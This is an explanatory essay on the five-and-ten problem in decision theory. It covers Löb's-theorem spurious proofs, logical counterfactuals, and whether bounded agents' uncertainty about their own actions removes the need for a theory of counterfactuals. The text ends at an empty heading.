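# Do Bounded Agents Need Logical Counterfactuals? The Reply That Practical Agents Never Know Their Own Actions in Advance

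## What is the five-and-ten problem?

The five-and-ten problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among the actions open to it. An agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about how much money it ends up with. It should take the ten. But several natural ways of writing the agent as a computer program that can reason about its own code produce an agent that takes the five, and its reasoning is logically valid. *5-and-10*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion took place, gives an informal version of that reasoning: I know that I always take the larger sum, so if I take the $5, it must be worth more than the $10. Therefore I should take the $5.

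Whether a real program would make this mistake depends on what it can deduce about itself, so stating the problem precisely requires writing the program down. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked readers to imagine being an AI that has its own source code and a record of all its memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote such an agent in a few lines of code. Benja Fallenstein then noticed that agents of this type could choose bad actions because of their own reasoning, and Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, built one that did. (UDT is updateless decision theory, Dai's proposal that an agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed it to.) The name "5-and-10 problem" appears in the title of Fallenstein's *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling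 agents formalism*, a short note from a December 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Most people now learn about the problem from a survey by two MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), *Embedded Agency*.

### A program inside the world it reasons about

Textbook decision theory treats the agent as separate from the environment it is deciding about. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the input with the best output. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her action is one more fact about that environment, and since she takes only one, she has no function to evaluate on different inputs.

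The five-and-ten problem reduces Emmy's situation to two small programs. The agent, A, returns 5 or 10. The universe, U, calls A and returns the resulting amount of money. A has the source code of both programs. It can have its own because a program can contain a reference to its own complete text, a technique called quining. Neither program uses randomness, so "A() = 5" is already true or false, like a statement of arithmetic, before anyone runs either program.

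In a universe this small, A can just run U twice, replacing U's call to A with 5 the first time and 10 the second. When a commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post asked what his more elaborate method added in such cases, Slepnev replied, "Admittedly, not much." The shortcut fails when the universe does not mark the agent's place in it, for instance when U calls a different program that provably returns the same value as A. An outside observer can see which part of the universe is the agent, but the agent has to separate itself from the rest of the universe from the inside. Demski and Garrabrant consider this separation most of the problem.

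### Conditional expectations and the division 0/0

One simple rule for such an agent is to treat its own action as a piece of evidence. Let P stand for the agent's probabilities and U for its utility, here measured in dollars. The conditional expectation of an action a is the average utility the agent expects given that it takes a:

E[U | a] = Σ u · P(U = u | a), summing over the possible payoffs u,

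where P(U = u | a) = P(U = u and a) / P(a).

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest E[U | a]. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) count it among the field's earliest proposals and credit it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.3 to taking the $5 and 0.7 to taking the $10, and is certain that its payoff U will equal the value of the bill it takes. Then P(U = 5 and A = 5) is 0.3, and dividing by P(A = 5) gives 1, so E[U | 5] = 5. The same calculation gives E[U | 10] = 10, so the agent takes the $10. The action probabilities cancel, so the result would be the same if the agent assigned 0.0003 to taking the $5 instead of 0.3.

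EDT's formula fails when the agent gives an action probability zero. Suppose the agent is certain that it will take the $5. Then P(A = 10) = 0, so P(U = 10 and A = 10) = 0 too, and the formula gives 0/0. This leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined, so EDT can't compare it with taking the $5.

An agent could become that certain by being logically omniscient, as standard probability theory assumes. A probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every logical falsehood, so a perfect Bayesian is sure of the trillionth digit of pi without doing any arithmetic. A's code determines A's output, so if A knows its own code and is logically omniscient, it gives probability 1 to the action it will take and 0 to all the others.

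Demski and Garrabrant think the five-and-ten problem is unavoidable for a logically omniscient agent, one that knows every consequence of what it knows, but can also arise for a bounded reasoner, meaning an agent with limited compute. The agent in their main example has only limited time to think. Other people think boundedness solves the whole problem, because no physical machine is logically omniscient and an agent that cannot work out every consequence of what it knows would stay unsure of its own action.

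### The agent that takes the five

That agent never mentions probability. It looks for proofs about what each action would bring:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    for a long but limited time, search for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A() = 5 → U() = x)  and  (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        with x and y drawn from {0, 5, 10}
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
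    otherwise: return 10
```

The arrow is the "if … then" of ordinary logic. Given a long enough search, A always returns 5. This is surprising because U returns 10 when A returns 10, so one expects the search to find no proof with x greater than y and A to return its default of 10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, about formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. Write □P for "P is provable". Löb showed that if the system can prove that a proof of P would imply the truth of P, then it can prove P. In symbols:

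□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for those P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because it seems that any trustworthy system should be able to assert this about itself for every P. It follows that if a sentence would become true as a result of being proved, and the system can prove this, then the sentence has a proof. Programs that reason about their own output generate sentences of this type, which is why so many of MIRI's papers cite the theorem, as Patrick LaVictoire explains in the introduction reproduced in the institute's *New report* (2015).

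Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent's search finds it. In this proof x is 5 and y is 0, so x > y, and A returns 5.
3. Since A returned 5, U returns 5. That makes the first half of P true.
4. The second half of P begins "if A() = 10", which is now false. In classical logic an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true whatever comes after the "then". So the second half is true as well, and with it the whole of P.
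5. Steps 1 to 4 used nothing except the source code of A and U. The formal system has that code, so it can go through the same steps and prove □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The search finds this proof, and A returns 5.

(Strictly, the agent's search has a limit, so "provable" has to mean "provable within the limit". The argument then needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Such versions exist, and they are the reason for the condition that the search be long enough.)

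Every step is valid, and the agent ends up believing nothing false. Once A has returned 5, "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true. So is "if A() = 10 then U() = 10", which follows directly from the code of U. The agent can prove both. The proof that uses the second sentence, with x = 5 and y = 10, has no effect, because this agent abandons its default only for a proof with x greater than y. The search therefore continues until it reaches P.

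### The default action and the order of the search

A returns five if its search finds a proof and ten if it doesn't. If the roles were swapped, the problem would disappear, because the legitimate proof that the $10 pays more would be enough to make A take the $10. It is reasonable to suspect that the example is rigged. The LessWrong post *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* complains that a version of the agent that searches only for P isn't trying to maximise utility and just has one arbitrary sentence hard-coded into it.

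Fallenstein's note predates the complaint but contains a good reply to it. Realistic agents usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is best, so a sensible design gives the agent a fallback and lets it switch only when it can prove that another action does better. Fallenstein calls such agents meliorizers. If the fallback is worth 10 and the alternative is worth 5, the meliorizer can prove that the fallback would bring 1 and switch to the 5. The claim about the fallback is then vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take it. This can happen without anyone choosing a peculiar sentence for the agent to prove.

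The note also attributes the problem to comparing actions. An agent avoids the problem if it needs only a proof that its chosen action reaches some fixed level, say at least $7, because it never considers what the other action would have earned.

Suppose the agent has no default and instead looks for any proof that assigns a payoff to each action, then takes the action with the higher payoff. Its choice then depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the non-spurious proof is very short. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is luck, since spurious proofs can be short too, and their length hardly increases when the universe becomes harder to predict.

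Slepnev had shown in 2012 how this could happen by accident. His agent gets its proof from a separate program, and if the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, the agent takes that action. Slepnev wrote a version of that program that uses Löb's theorem to produce a valid proof for the action worth 5, when the other action is worth 10. He then changed the universe so that it runs a long computation before returning the 10. Any non-spurious proof that the other action is better must work through that computation, so it becomes long too. The spurious proof doesn't involve that branch of the code, so it stays about as short as before. An ordinary proof searcher that starts with the actions likely to have shorter proofs may now find the spurious one. If the long computation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might take the right action because of a spurious proof.

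Slepnev's earlier agent of 2010 does better because it doesn't act on the first proof it finds. It goes through every proof up to a maximum length, notes every payoff it can prove for each action, and then takes the action with the largest. Suppose it found a spurious proof that taking the $5 leads to a million. That would be the largest payoff on its list, so it would take the $5 and get only $5, contradicting the proof. So no such proof exists as long as the proof system is consistent. A spuriously low figure for the $10 does no harm either, because the correct figure is also on the list and is higher. This guarantee fails if the world is so complicated that the proof of the correct figure exceeds the maximum length.

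### Counterfactuals with an impossible premise

These agents all use "A() = 10 → U() = y" as if it meant "if I took the $10, I would get y". But the arrow only rules out the case where A returns 10 and U returns something other than y, so if the agent takes the $5, the implication is true for every y.

The agent needs a logical counterfactual, a claim about what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not in fact give. This is harder to make sense of than an everyday counterfactual such as "if the bus had been late, I would have missed the train", whose premise is logically possible. A deterministic program that returns 5 could not have returned 10 without being a different program, so the premise of the logical counterfactual contradicts itself. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, calls such claims counterpossibles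 and notes that some of them seem perfectly sensible. For example, most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. The claim that much of the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP seems reasonable now, and would seem just as reasonable after somebody proved P ≠ NP. Yet classical logic lets one derive anything from a contradiction, so after such a proof, both the failure of cryptography and its survival would formally follow from P = NP.

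Their paper gives a small example of what goes wrong when a material conditional is used as the counterfactual. A program always returns Low, and the outcomes are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. A proof-based evaluator goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looking for an action that provably leads to each one. If it tries Med before High, it proves that the program never returns Med, so "if Med then 3" is vacuously true, and it reports Med as the best available action.

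In that example the error inflates an action's value. The five-and-ten agent errs in the other direction, and the error protects itself. A spurious counterfactual is a false low estimate of an action that the agent holds because it does not take that action. Alignment Forum's *Spurious Counterfactuals* gives the case of an agent that knows it goes left: it is then logically true that going right would bring it −10, and by Löb's theorem this can be enough to make it go left. (The conditional is true as a piece of logic. As an estimate of what going right would bring, it is badly wrong.)

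People make similarly absurd predictions without harm. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the $10 and asks what would have to be true for them to take the $5. The answer might be "I'd have to be blind!", which is absurd, but it concerns the worse option, so the person still picks the better one. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the $10 while taking the $5. It seems hard for a human to get into that position, and Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something nobody has yet written down. They worry that the standard account of choosing fails in a case where the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger amount of money. They aren't predicting that future machines will take $5 over $10.

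### Missing estimates and wrong estimates

The name "five-and-ten problem" is often used for both the division by zero and the spurious proof, but they are different problems. With 0/0, the agent has no estimate for the action it won't take, while a spurious counterfactual gives it a wrong estimate.

Any positive action probability, however tiny, makes E[U | a] defined, but Soares and Fallenstein use a cosmic-ray example to show that the resulting estimate can still mislead the agent. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and will take the better one only if a cosmic ray strikes its circuits. To use invented numbers, suppose the worse action is taking $5 and the better one is taking $10, the chance of a strike is one in a million, and an agent damaged this way would pay $8 to be reset. The conditional expectation of taking the $10 is then 10 − 8 =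 $2, compared with $5 for taking the $5. The agent therefore takes the $5, because the only worlds in which it sees itself taking the $10 are those in which it has been damaged. The $2 estimate is accurate for those worlds, but it is useless as a guide to what an undamaged agent would get by taking the $10.

Checking the agent's beliefs for truth doesn't catch the error either. In the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post, one reader described an agent that replaces proofs with a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements. Action 1 yields 1000 and action 2 yields 5. A malicious probability function gives 99% to "action 1 leads to 1" and 99% to "action 2 leads to 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5 instead of 1000. Both statements are then true, the first vacuously because the agent didn't take action 1, so the function would score well if judged by how little probability it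 gives to falsehoods.

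## What does the bounded-reasoner reply claim, and who defends it?

Every agent that took the five in these examples was certain or nearly certain of its own action, or could prove things about it. One response is that nobody will ever build an agent in that position. A machine with limited compute doesn't know what it will choose until it has chosen. In the meantime it can ask how much it expects to get if it takes the $5 and how much if it takes the $10, and then take whichever is worth more. This is the bounded-reasoner reply, and it has five premises:

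1. A bounded agent cannot compute its choice before it makes it.
2. So while it is deliberating, it gives every option a probability strictly between 0 and 1.
3. So the conditional expectation E[U | a] is defined for every option a.
4. These conditional expectations are good enough to choose by.
5. So practical agents need no theory of logical counterfactuals.

A chess program that has a minute for each move illustrates the first premise. It can't spend that minute working out which move it will choose and then spend another minute choosing it. If it works out the answer after ten seconds, it has finished choosing early. Premise 2 adds that an agent shouldn't be certain of something it hasn't worked out, although it might become certain in another way, such as by remembering what it did last time. Premise 3 is arithmetic, because the formula for E[U | a] fails only when P(a) is zero.

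Premise 4 doesn't follow from premise 3, and most of the disagreement is about the gap between them.

### From a defined estimate to a good one

Suppose an agent is still thinking, and gives probability 0.999 to taking the $5 and 0.001 to taking the $10. It is sure that taking the $5 would bring $5. Let q be the probability it gives to receiving $10 if it takes the $10, with the remaining 1 − q on receiving nothing. Then

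E[U | 10] = 10q,

and the agent prefers the $5 whenever q is below one half. The laws of probability allow any q from 0 to 1. An agent with q = 0 is as coherent as an agent with q = 1, and it takes the $5.

The mistake would also be hard to spot from the agent's other beliefs. The agent forecasts total winnings of 0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 10q, which is $4.995 if q is 0 and $5.005 if q is 1, so anyone comparing its forecasts with its results would have only a one-cent difference to detect.

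A conditional expectation is *defined* if the formula gives a number, *accurate* if that number is close to what the action would bring, and *correctable* if experience would fix the number when it is wrong. Premises 1 to 3 show only that the expectation is defined. To choose well, an agent needs it to be accurate, or correctable with enough chances to learn before a mistake does serious harm.

In Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example, the agent's estimate for the better action is defined but has no other merit. Experience would only confirm it, because the agent takes that action only when it is damaged. By contrast, a healthy agent that underrates the $10 but sometimes picks it by accident would soon discover its mistake.

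Demski relies mainly on error correction. In *CDT=EDT=UDT* (2019), he says that it makes no sense to ask an agent for good counterfactuals in any single situation, since it may not know how to reason about that situation. We can ask that the agent eventually correct errors that make the observed consequences differ predictably from what it expected. This helps with actions the agent takes, but the five-and-ten agent is wrong about the action it doesn't take.

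### Christiano's case for EDT and Taylor's objection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT*, argued that the balance of evidence strongly favours EDT over its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT). CDT evaluates an action by imagining that something outside the agent forces the action to happen and asking what the action would cause. Christiano treated CDT as a special case of EDT, in which the agent's action is independent of the other things the agent cares about. If he is right, agents should choose by conditional expectations, which is most of what premise 4 requires.

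Jessica Taylor, who had worked on decision theory at MIRI, commented that Christiano hadn't dealt with actions of probability zero. CDT can handle these because one can imagine forcing an action that the agent would never take, whereas EDT gets 0/0 when it conditions on such an action. Eleven days after his first post, Christiano published *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), subtitled "Conditioning on the impossible". He opened it by saying that he had left out an important argument for CDT.

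Taylor's own follow-up is the best support I can give the step from defined to accurate.

Her post, *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018), grew out of that comment. She had noticed that an EDT agent can get stuck in a loop where it thinks it always takes the $5, so its estimate for the $10 is unreliable and may be low, and it never takes the $10. But the loop is extremely unstable, because the agent's estimates become perfect as soon as it gives any probability to taking the $10. Taylor used this to design a variant of EDT that always takes the $10.

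In terms of the example above, Taylor's agent has q = 1. It knows what the universe does with each bill, and the only thing missing was a nonzero probability to divide by. The five-and-ten universe is two lines long, so a bounded agent could plausibly know this while still being unsure which bill it will take.

In a more complicated universe, the reply's premises become harder to satisfy together. Premise 1 assumes that the agent can't work out everything that follows from what it knows, but Premise 4 assumes that it has worked out what each action would lead to, including actions it is very unlikely to take. An agent with too little compute to predict its own choice may also have too little to predict the results of the alternatives.

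### Where the uncertainty comes from

People who think uncertainty solves the problem disagree about why the agent is uncertain. One explanation is that the agent hasn't finished thinking. The LessWrong post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a setting that occasionally makes the agent explore, meaning that it takes an action that looks worse. A commenter called exploration a hack and wrote that the right decision theory should manage with "the natural amount of uncertainty". They gave the example "I'm not sure what I'll do because I haven't finished thinking", when there might still be a good argument for any of the options. This is close to premises 1 and 2, but the commenter presented it as something they would like to see formalized.

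Another reader asked why, in that case, nearly all algorithms for multi-armed bandits explore. (A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the algorithm repeatedly chooses a lever.) These algorithms explore to avoid getting stuck with too low an estimate for some lever. The answer was that a bandit problem has many rounds, so what the algorithm learns early is useful later, while exploring in a one-off choice just to make the counterfactuals well-defined is a hack.

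A third participant agreed that exploration is a hack but was happy to rely on it for now, and thought the source of the uncertainty had no bearing on the question of counterfactuals. The last point seems right, because q can still be 0 even if unfinished thinking is what keeps P(A = 10) at 0.001.

Demski's remark about ruling out actions is in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. He had argued for some time that CDT and EDT should agree, and each of his arguments assumed that every action has a nonzero probability. He had usually justified this assumption with exploration, but he notes that one could also argue that it is implausible for an agent to know enough about what it will do to rule out an action completely before deciding. The post explains why he gave up the view that CDT and EDT should agree. He had been thinking about a case in which a perfect predictor controls what the agent sees, so that the agent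 can infer its action just by looking. This made him revise his view even for cases where every action has a positive probability.

In another version of the reply, an AI might know its source code perfectly but be unsure whether its hardware will execute it correctly. Demski and Garrabrant say people often suggest this but that it often doesn't help, because an agent that is 95% sure it is in a five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%.

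### Gurkenglas's grain of uncertainty

The most detailed proposal comes from Gurkenglas, a commenter on *Decision Theory* by abramdemski (Demski's username) and Garrabrant (2018), the forum version of a chapter of *Embedded Agency*. Gurkenglas wanted to handle the five-and-ten problem with an "inconsequential grain of uncertainty". The agent outputs a probability p of taking the $10, instead of outputting 5 or 10, and p can never be exactly 0 or 1. Its utility is then a linear function of p, and the agent searches for a proof of which linear function it is.

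Suppose that the agent finds the spurious proof, according to which the $5 brings 5 and the $10 brings 0. It then makes p as small as it can. Call this smallest value ε. According to the proof, its utility should be

(1 − ε) · 5 + ε · 0 = 5 − 5ε,

but the universe gives it

(1 − ε) · 5 + ε · 10 = 5 + 5ε.

This agent occasionally takes the $10, so the claim about the $10 is false instead of vacuously true. The argument from Löb's theorem fails because it requires the claim to be true if the agent proves it.

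Garrabrant replied that this is a little exploration, because the agent really does take the $10 with some small probability. He thought that uncertainty alone would be worse, since an agent that never takes the $10 has no good reason to think that it might. Exploration also has drawbacks. For example, an agent that tries everything will sometimes do something irreversible, like shutting itself off.

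Gurkenglas then said that ε was meant to be infinitesimal, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Events with this probability never happen and are included only so that the agent doesn't divide by zero. Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent an infinite sequence of private random bits, having it explore if they are all zeros, and promising it that the bits don't affect the rest of the world. Conditioning on the bits being all zeros is basically the same as reaching in from outside and changing what the agent does, so the designer has given the agent a causal counterfactual. If Garrabrant is right, the proposal is no evidence for premise 5, because it builds in what the reply says practical agents can do without.

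Garrabrant also gave an example where the promise is hard to keep. The agent and a twin with the same source code face the same two bills, and both get nothing if they act differently. The agent can prove that the twin does whatever it does, which makes its utility 5 + 5p. But it can also prove, by Löb's theorem, that the twin takes the $5, which makes its utility 5 − 5p. Gurkenglas hadn't specified what the agent does when it finds two different lines. Garrabrant assumed that it defaults to the $5, in which case both twins take the $5 and the proof about the twin is correct.

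In the last reply of the exchange, Gurkenglas answered that each twin has its own random bit, so the agent can't prove that they will act alike. It can prove only that they will with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and its expected utility from aiming for the $10 still rounds to 10.

### Pruss on imperfect agents

Philosophers outside this community face the same difficulty. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, considers a perfectly rational agent that chooses between A and B by comparing E[U | A] with E[U | B]. If A has the higher expectation, the agent has zero probability of choosing B, so E[U | B] is undefined and the comparison can't explain the choice.

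His first thought was that this isn't a big deal, because we aren't perfectly rational and there is always some chance that we will do B by mistake. This supports premise 2 with the possibility of mistakes rather than with limited compute.

Pruss isn't entirely satisfied with this, for two reasons. The first is that even imperfect people seem to have no chance of choosing some options. Someone choosing between a donut and a year of torture might say they have zero chance of choosing the torture. The expected utility of the torture is then undefined, and it is unclear what makes choosing the donut rational. Pruss is unsure whether this is a good objection.

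His second reason concerns Good's Theorem, which people usually take to mean that, under some independence conditions, a perfectly rational agent can expect to do at least as well with more information as with less. This is false for imperfect agents, who may respond badly to what they learn. So to use the theorem, one has to make sense of what a perfectly rational agent would choose. That agent chooses by expected utility, which brings back the division by zero. The theorem is still mathematically true but becomes difficult to apply. Pruss thinks one could probably extend it to the limiting case of imperfect agents that approach perfection, but says it would be nice not to have to.

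Neither of these reasons shows that an imperfect agent will choose badly. Pruss objects that decision theory is supposed to describe ideal choice, and the reply works only for agents that fall short of the ideal. Relying on mistakes raises a further worry, which he doesn't discuss. If I could only end up doing B by mistake, then E[U | B] estimates what happens when I make a mistake, and it has the same flaw as the estimate in the cosmic-ray example.

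### What Demski and Garrabrant were after

Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to make the mistake in the five-and-ten problem. The reply would be a strong objection if they did. They discuss agents that know their own actions because such agents reveal a confusion about what it means for an action to have consequences. At the end of *Embedded Agency* they add that they aren't imagining real systems that are "bad at counterfactuals" and cause problems as a result, or future AI systems written in second-order logic. In most cases they don't try to connect a research problem directly to a specific failure.

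They do think the confusion matters in practice, but less directly. They think it would be bad if AI developers were still using confused concepts of agency when trying to build powerful optimizers, and they doubt the confusion will clear up by default as people build more capable systems.

Demski and Garrabrant accept premise 5 if it means that engineers can build machines that take the $10 without first solving the problem of logical counterfactuals. Humans take the $10 without such a theory, and evolution produced human brains without one.

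Premise 5 could also mean that nothing is left to explain, because uncertainty and conditional expectations already account for how agents compare their options. Demski and Garrabrant reject this because they think bounded reasoners can run into the problem too. They also consider the idea that counterfactuals are subjective and that the agent just invents them. They answer that intelligent agents still do something in the real world to make decisions, and that a theory should describe it.

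Examples of working agents don't settle this second question, since the agents might work for some other reason. In a comment reproduced under the forum post, Demski says that spurious reasoning is easier to produce in formal reasoners that think about themselves fully, as natural parts of the world, than in reasoners with a pre-programmed division between themselves and everything else. A chess program has such a division. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess as a function from moves to positions, so it can find the result of each move without consulting any beliefs about which move it will make. It would choose equally well if it were certain of its move in advance, so its success isn't evidence that uncertainty protects it from spurious reasoning.

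## Can an agent be certain of its choice before making it?

Premise 2 of the bounded-reasoner reply is that an agent gives every option a probability strictly between 0 and 1 until it has chosen. The usual argument for this premise starts from the fact that an agent can't find out what it will do by running itself first. Suppose a program A begins by simulating its own run step by step, so that it can see the result before it chooses. The simulated copy begins by simulating another copy, which does the same, and no copy ever reaches a choice. More generally, if A's whole run takes T steps, a step-by-step simulation of that run takes at least T steps, and A needs at least one more to output its answer. T would then have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible.

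An agent could get its forecast from someone else instead. But a contrarian agent could ask a forecaster which bill it will take and then take the other one, so any answer the forecaster gives is wrong. (Alan Turing used the same trick to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt.) The blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) states the general claim that if an agent is free to choose, it will not always be possible to predict its action, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't randomise.

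The contrarian only defeats forecasts that it hears in time. Someone with a faster computer could run its program, put the result in a sealed envelope and be right every time. And most agents aren't contrarians. A deterministic agent choosing between two bills can respond to an announced forecast in only four ways:

| Agent | Told it will take the $5 | Told it will take the $10 | Forecasts that come true |
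| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always takes the $10 | takes the $10 | takes the $10 | $10 |
| Always takes the $5 | takes the $5 | takes the $5 | $5 |
| Conformist | takes the $5 | takes the $10 | both |
| Contrarian | takes the $10 | takes the $5 | neither |

Three of these agents could believe a forecast of their own action before acting and be right. An agent that only wants more money, and knows what the bills are worth, should be in the top row. The EDT agent Taylor described, which can get stuck believing it always takes the $5, behaves like the conformist. Limited compute stops all four from fully simulating themselves, but only the contrarian can never believe a correct forecast of its own action.

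### The adversarial offer

An agent that only wants to maximise its money can have reason to do the opposite of what it expects itself to do. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between a₀, which pays 1/2 for certain, and a₁, which pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise.

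Suppose the agent is deterministic and logically omniscient, and picks whichever option it believes to be worth more. It knows its own choice, so it knows what both options are worth. If it knows it will choose a₀, then a₁ is worth 1 and a₀ is worth 1/2, so it chooses a₁. If it knows it will choose a₁, then a₁ is worth 0 and a₀ is still worth 1/2, so it chooses a₀. Either way, it does the opposite of what it knew it would do. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that no agent can comply with standard Bayesian decision theory in this problem.

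The contradiction depends on treating the value of a₁ as a fixed number that the agent can look up before acting. An agent that is unsure of its choice might make the same mistake in a milder form. If it gives probability p to choosing a₀, and treats its own choice as another unknown fact about the world, it will value a₁ at p, so the more confident it becomes that it will choose the safe option a₀, the more it values a₁.

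Conditional expectations avoid this. Given that the agent takes a₁, its program has chosen a₁, so the payoff is 0:

E[U | a₀] = 1/2 and E[U | a₁] = 0.

These figures hold for every p strictly between 0 and 1, and they are accurate because no agent receives the payoff of 1. So the bounded-reasoner reply handles this problem well. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that their own bounded agents learn to take the payoff of 1/2. But at p = 1, E[U | a₁] is again 0/0.

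The adversarial offer shows only that when an option's value depends on the agent not choosing it, the agent can't know its choice in advance, know what both options are worth and also choose the better one. The $10 bill is worth $10 whatever the agent does, so an agent that takes it can do all three without contradiction. Oesterheld and colleagues describe their example as extreme and unrealistic, and chose it for its simplicity. They think that games between rational players share its features, because each player reasons about the other, and one of them may gain by proving the other's beliefs about it wrong.

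### Predicting a program without running it

The step-counting argument applies only to an agent that simulates its whole run. People often know what a program will output without simulating all of it. Suppose an agent must choose between a $10 bill and the total of a thousand payments, and its program adds up the payments and takes the larger sum. Before adding anything, the agent notices that every payment is below one cent. The total must then be below $10, so the agent can prove that it will take the bill before most of its program has run.

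A defender of premise 1 can say that this agent has finished choosing early, like the chess program that works out its move after ten seconds. That seems right here, because the short proof compares the two options. But an agent can also learn what it will do from information that doesn't compare them.

An agent can be certain of its choice in advance from a record of its past behaviour, for example. If a deterministic agent finds a log showing that it took the $10 yesterday in the same situation, and knows that the log plays no part in its calculation, then it can be certain that it will take the $10 today, even if it has forgotten why it did so yesterday and hasn't yet looked at today's bills.

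Another source is testimony. *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, describes a case in which you volunteer for a psychology experiment and neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control your thoughts and behaviour. They tell you they will send you for a walk around campus at lunchtime, and you believe them, so you predict that you will go. The paper uses the case to argue that prediction and decision "remain stubbornly distinct". A decision also gives you a view of your future, but that view rests on your reasons for acting instead of on evidence about what is likely.

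An agent can also know a rule about itself. If it is certain that it takes the larger sum and that 10 is more than 5, it can conclude that it will take the $10. It then has P(A = 5) = 0, so E[U | 5] is undefined. This inference takes little compute, so a very limited agent could make it, perhaps more easily than a sophisticated one, which might doubt the rule.

An agent that lacks the compute to evaluate all its options can still be certain of its choice. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that can receive either 0.6 for certain or the value, 0 or 1, of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi. Calculating that digit is probably intractable, and if nobody with realistic resources can predict such digits better than chance, the sensible choice is the 0.6. An agent that follows this policy, and knows that it does, can be certain of its choice with no idea whether the digit is 1. So premise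 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because the agent can predict its own action even though it can't do the calculation that an ideal reasoner would do.

In Pruss's choice between a donut and a year of torture, the person also seems to know the answer without any calculation. A tiny chance of choosing torture by accident, such as during a seizure, would make the conditional expectation defined, and probably accurate enough, since a year of torture is terrible even for someone who never meant to choose it. But it seems strange to say that this expectation is how we know the donut is better. If a doctor could rule out all such accidents, the person would still know what torture is like and have a good reason to choose the donut.

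### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Philosophers have debated premise 2 since at least the 1970s, asking whether someone can give their options probabilities while deciding among them. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim that they can't. On the weak thesis, a person who is choosing doesn't give any option a probability of 0 or 1. On the strong thesis, the person doesn't give the options any probabilities at all.

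The bounded-reasoner reply needs something like the weak thesis. The strong thesis would be fatal to premise 2, which assumes that action probabilities exist.

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are the best-known defenders of the strong thesis. Even Levi's version of the weak thesis wouldn't help the reply. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Levi requires only that every option remain a serious possibility for the person choosing, and he thinks a serious possibility can have probability zero. For example, the proportion of heads in an infinite series of fair coin tosses settles at one half with probability 1, but a series in which it never settles is still possible. If an option can be a serious possibility with probability zero, its conditional expectation can still be undefined (0/0).

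Spohn's main argument, from 1977, is about bets. The standard way to measure how likely someone thinks an event is involves seeing which bets on it they will accept. This goes wrong when the event is their own choice. Suppose an agent is choosing between the $5 and the $10, and we offer it bets on the statement "you will take the $5".

- One bet costs $90 and returns $100 if the statement is true. The agent should buy it, take the $5 and end up with 5 + 10 = $15.
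- Another costs $1 and returns $5. The agent should refuse it, because winning the bet would leave it with 5 + 4 = $9, and it can get $10 by taking the other bill.

Normally, buying the $90 bet would mean the agent thinks the statement is at least 90% likely, and refusing the $1 bet would mean it thinks the statement is at most 20% likely. No probability fits both choices. The agent's decisions depend on how much it would gain by winning, not on the odds. Rabinowicz notes that the argument also assumes the agent is certain of its own rationality.

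Levi argues that an agent that prefers the $10 should pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $1 if it takes the $10, because it can make sure that it wins. If the agent's probability for an action is the rate at which it would bet on it, then its probability of taking the $10 is 1. The agent is then certain that it will take the $10, so by Levi's weak thesis, the $5 isn't really an option. The same would happen in every decision. Only the options that a rational agent would choose would be left, so the theory of rational choice would rule nothing out. Levi avoids this by denying that agents have such probabilities while deliberating, or at least that they can use them to calculate expected values. He calls these probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" as far as deliberation is concerned, but he doesn't say that having them is incoherent.

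Spohn also thought action probabilities were useless. On his view, a person chooses the action they like most, and how much they like it depends on what they think it will lead to, not on how likely they are to choose it.

### Replies to Levi and Spohn

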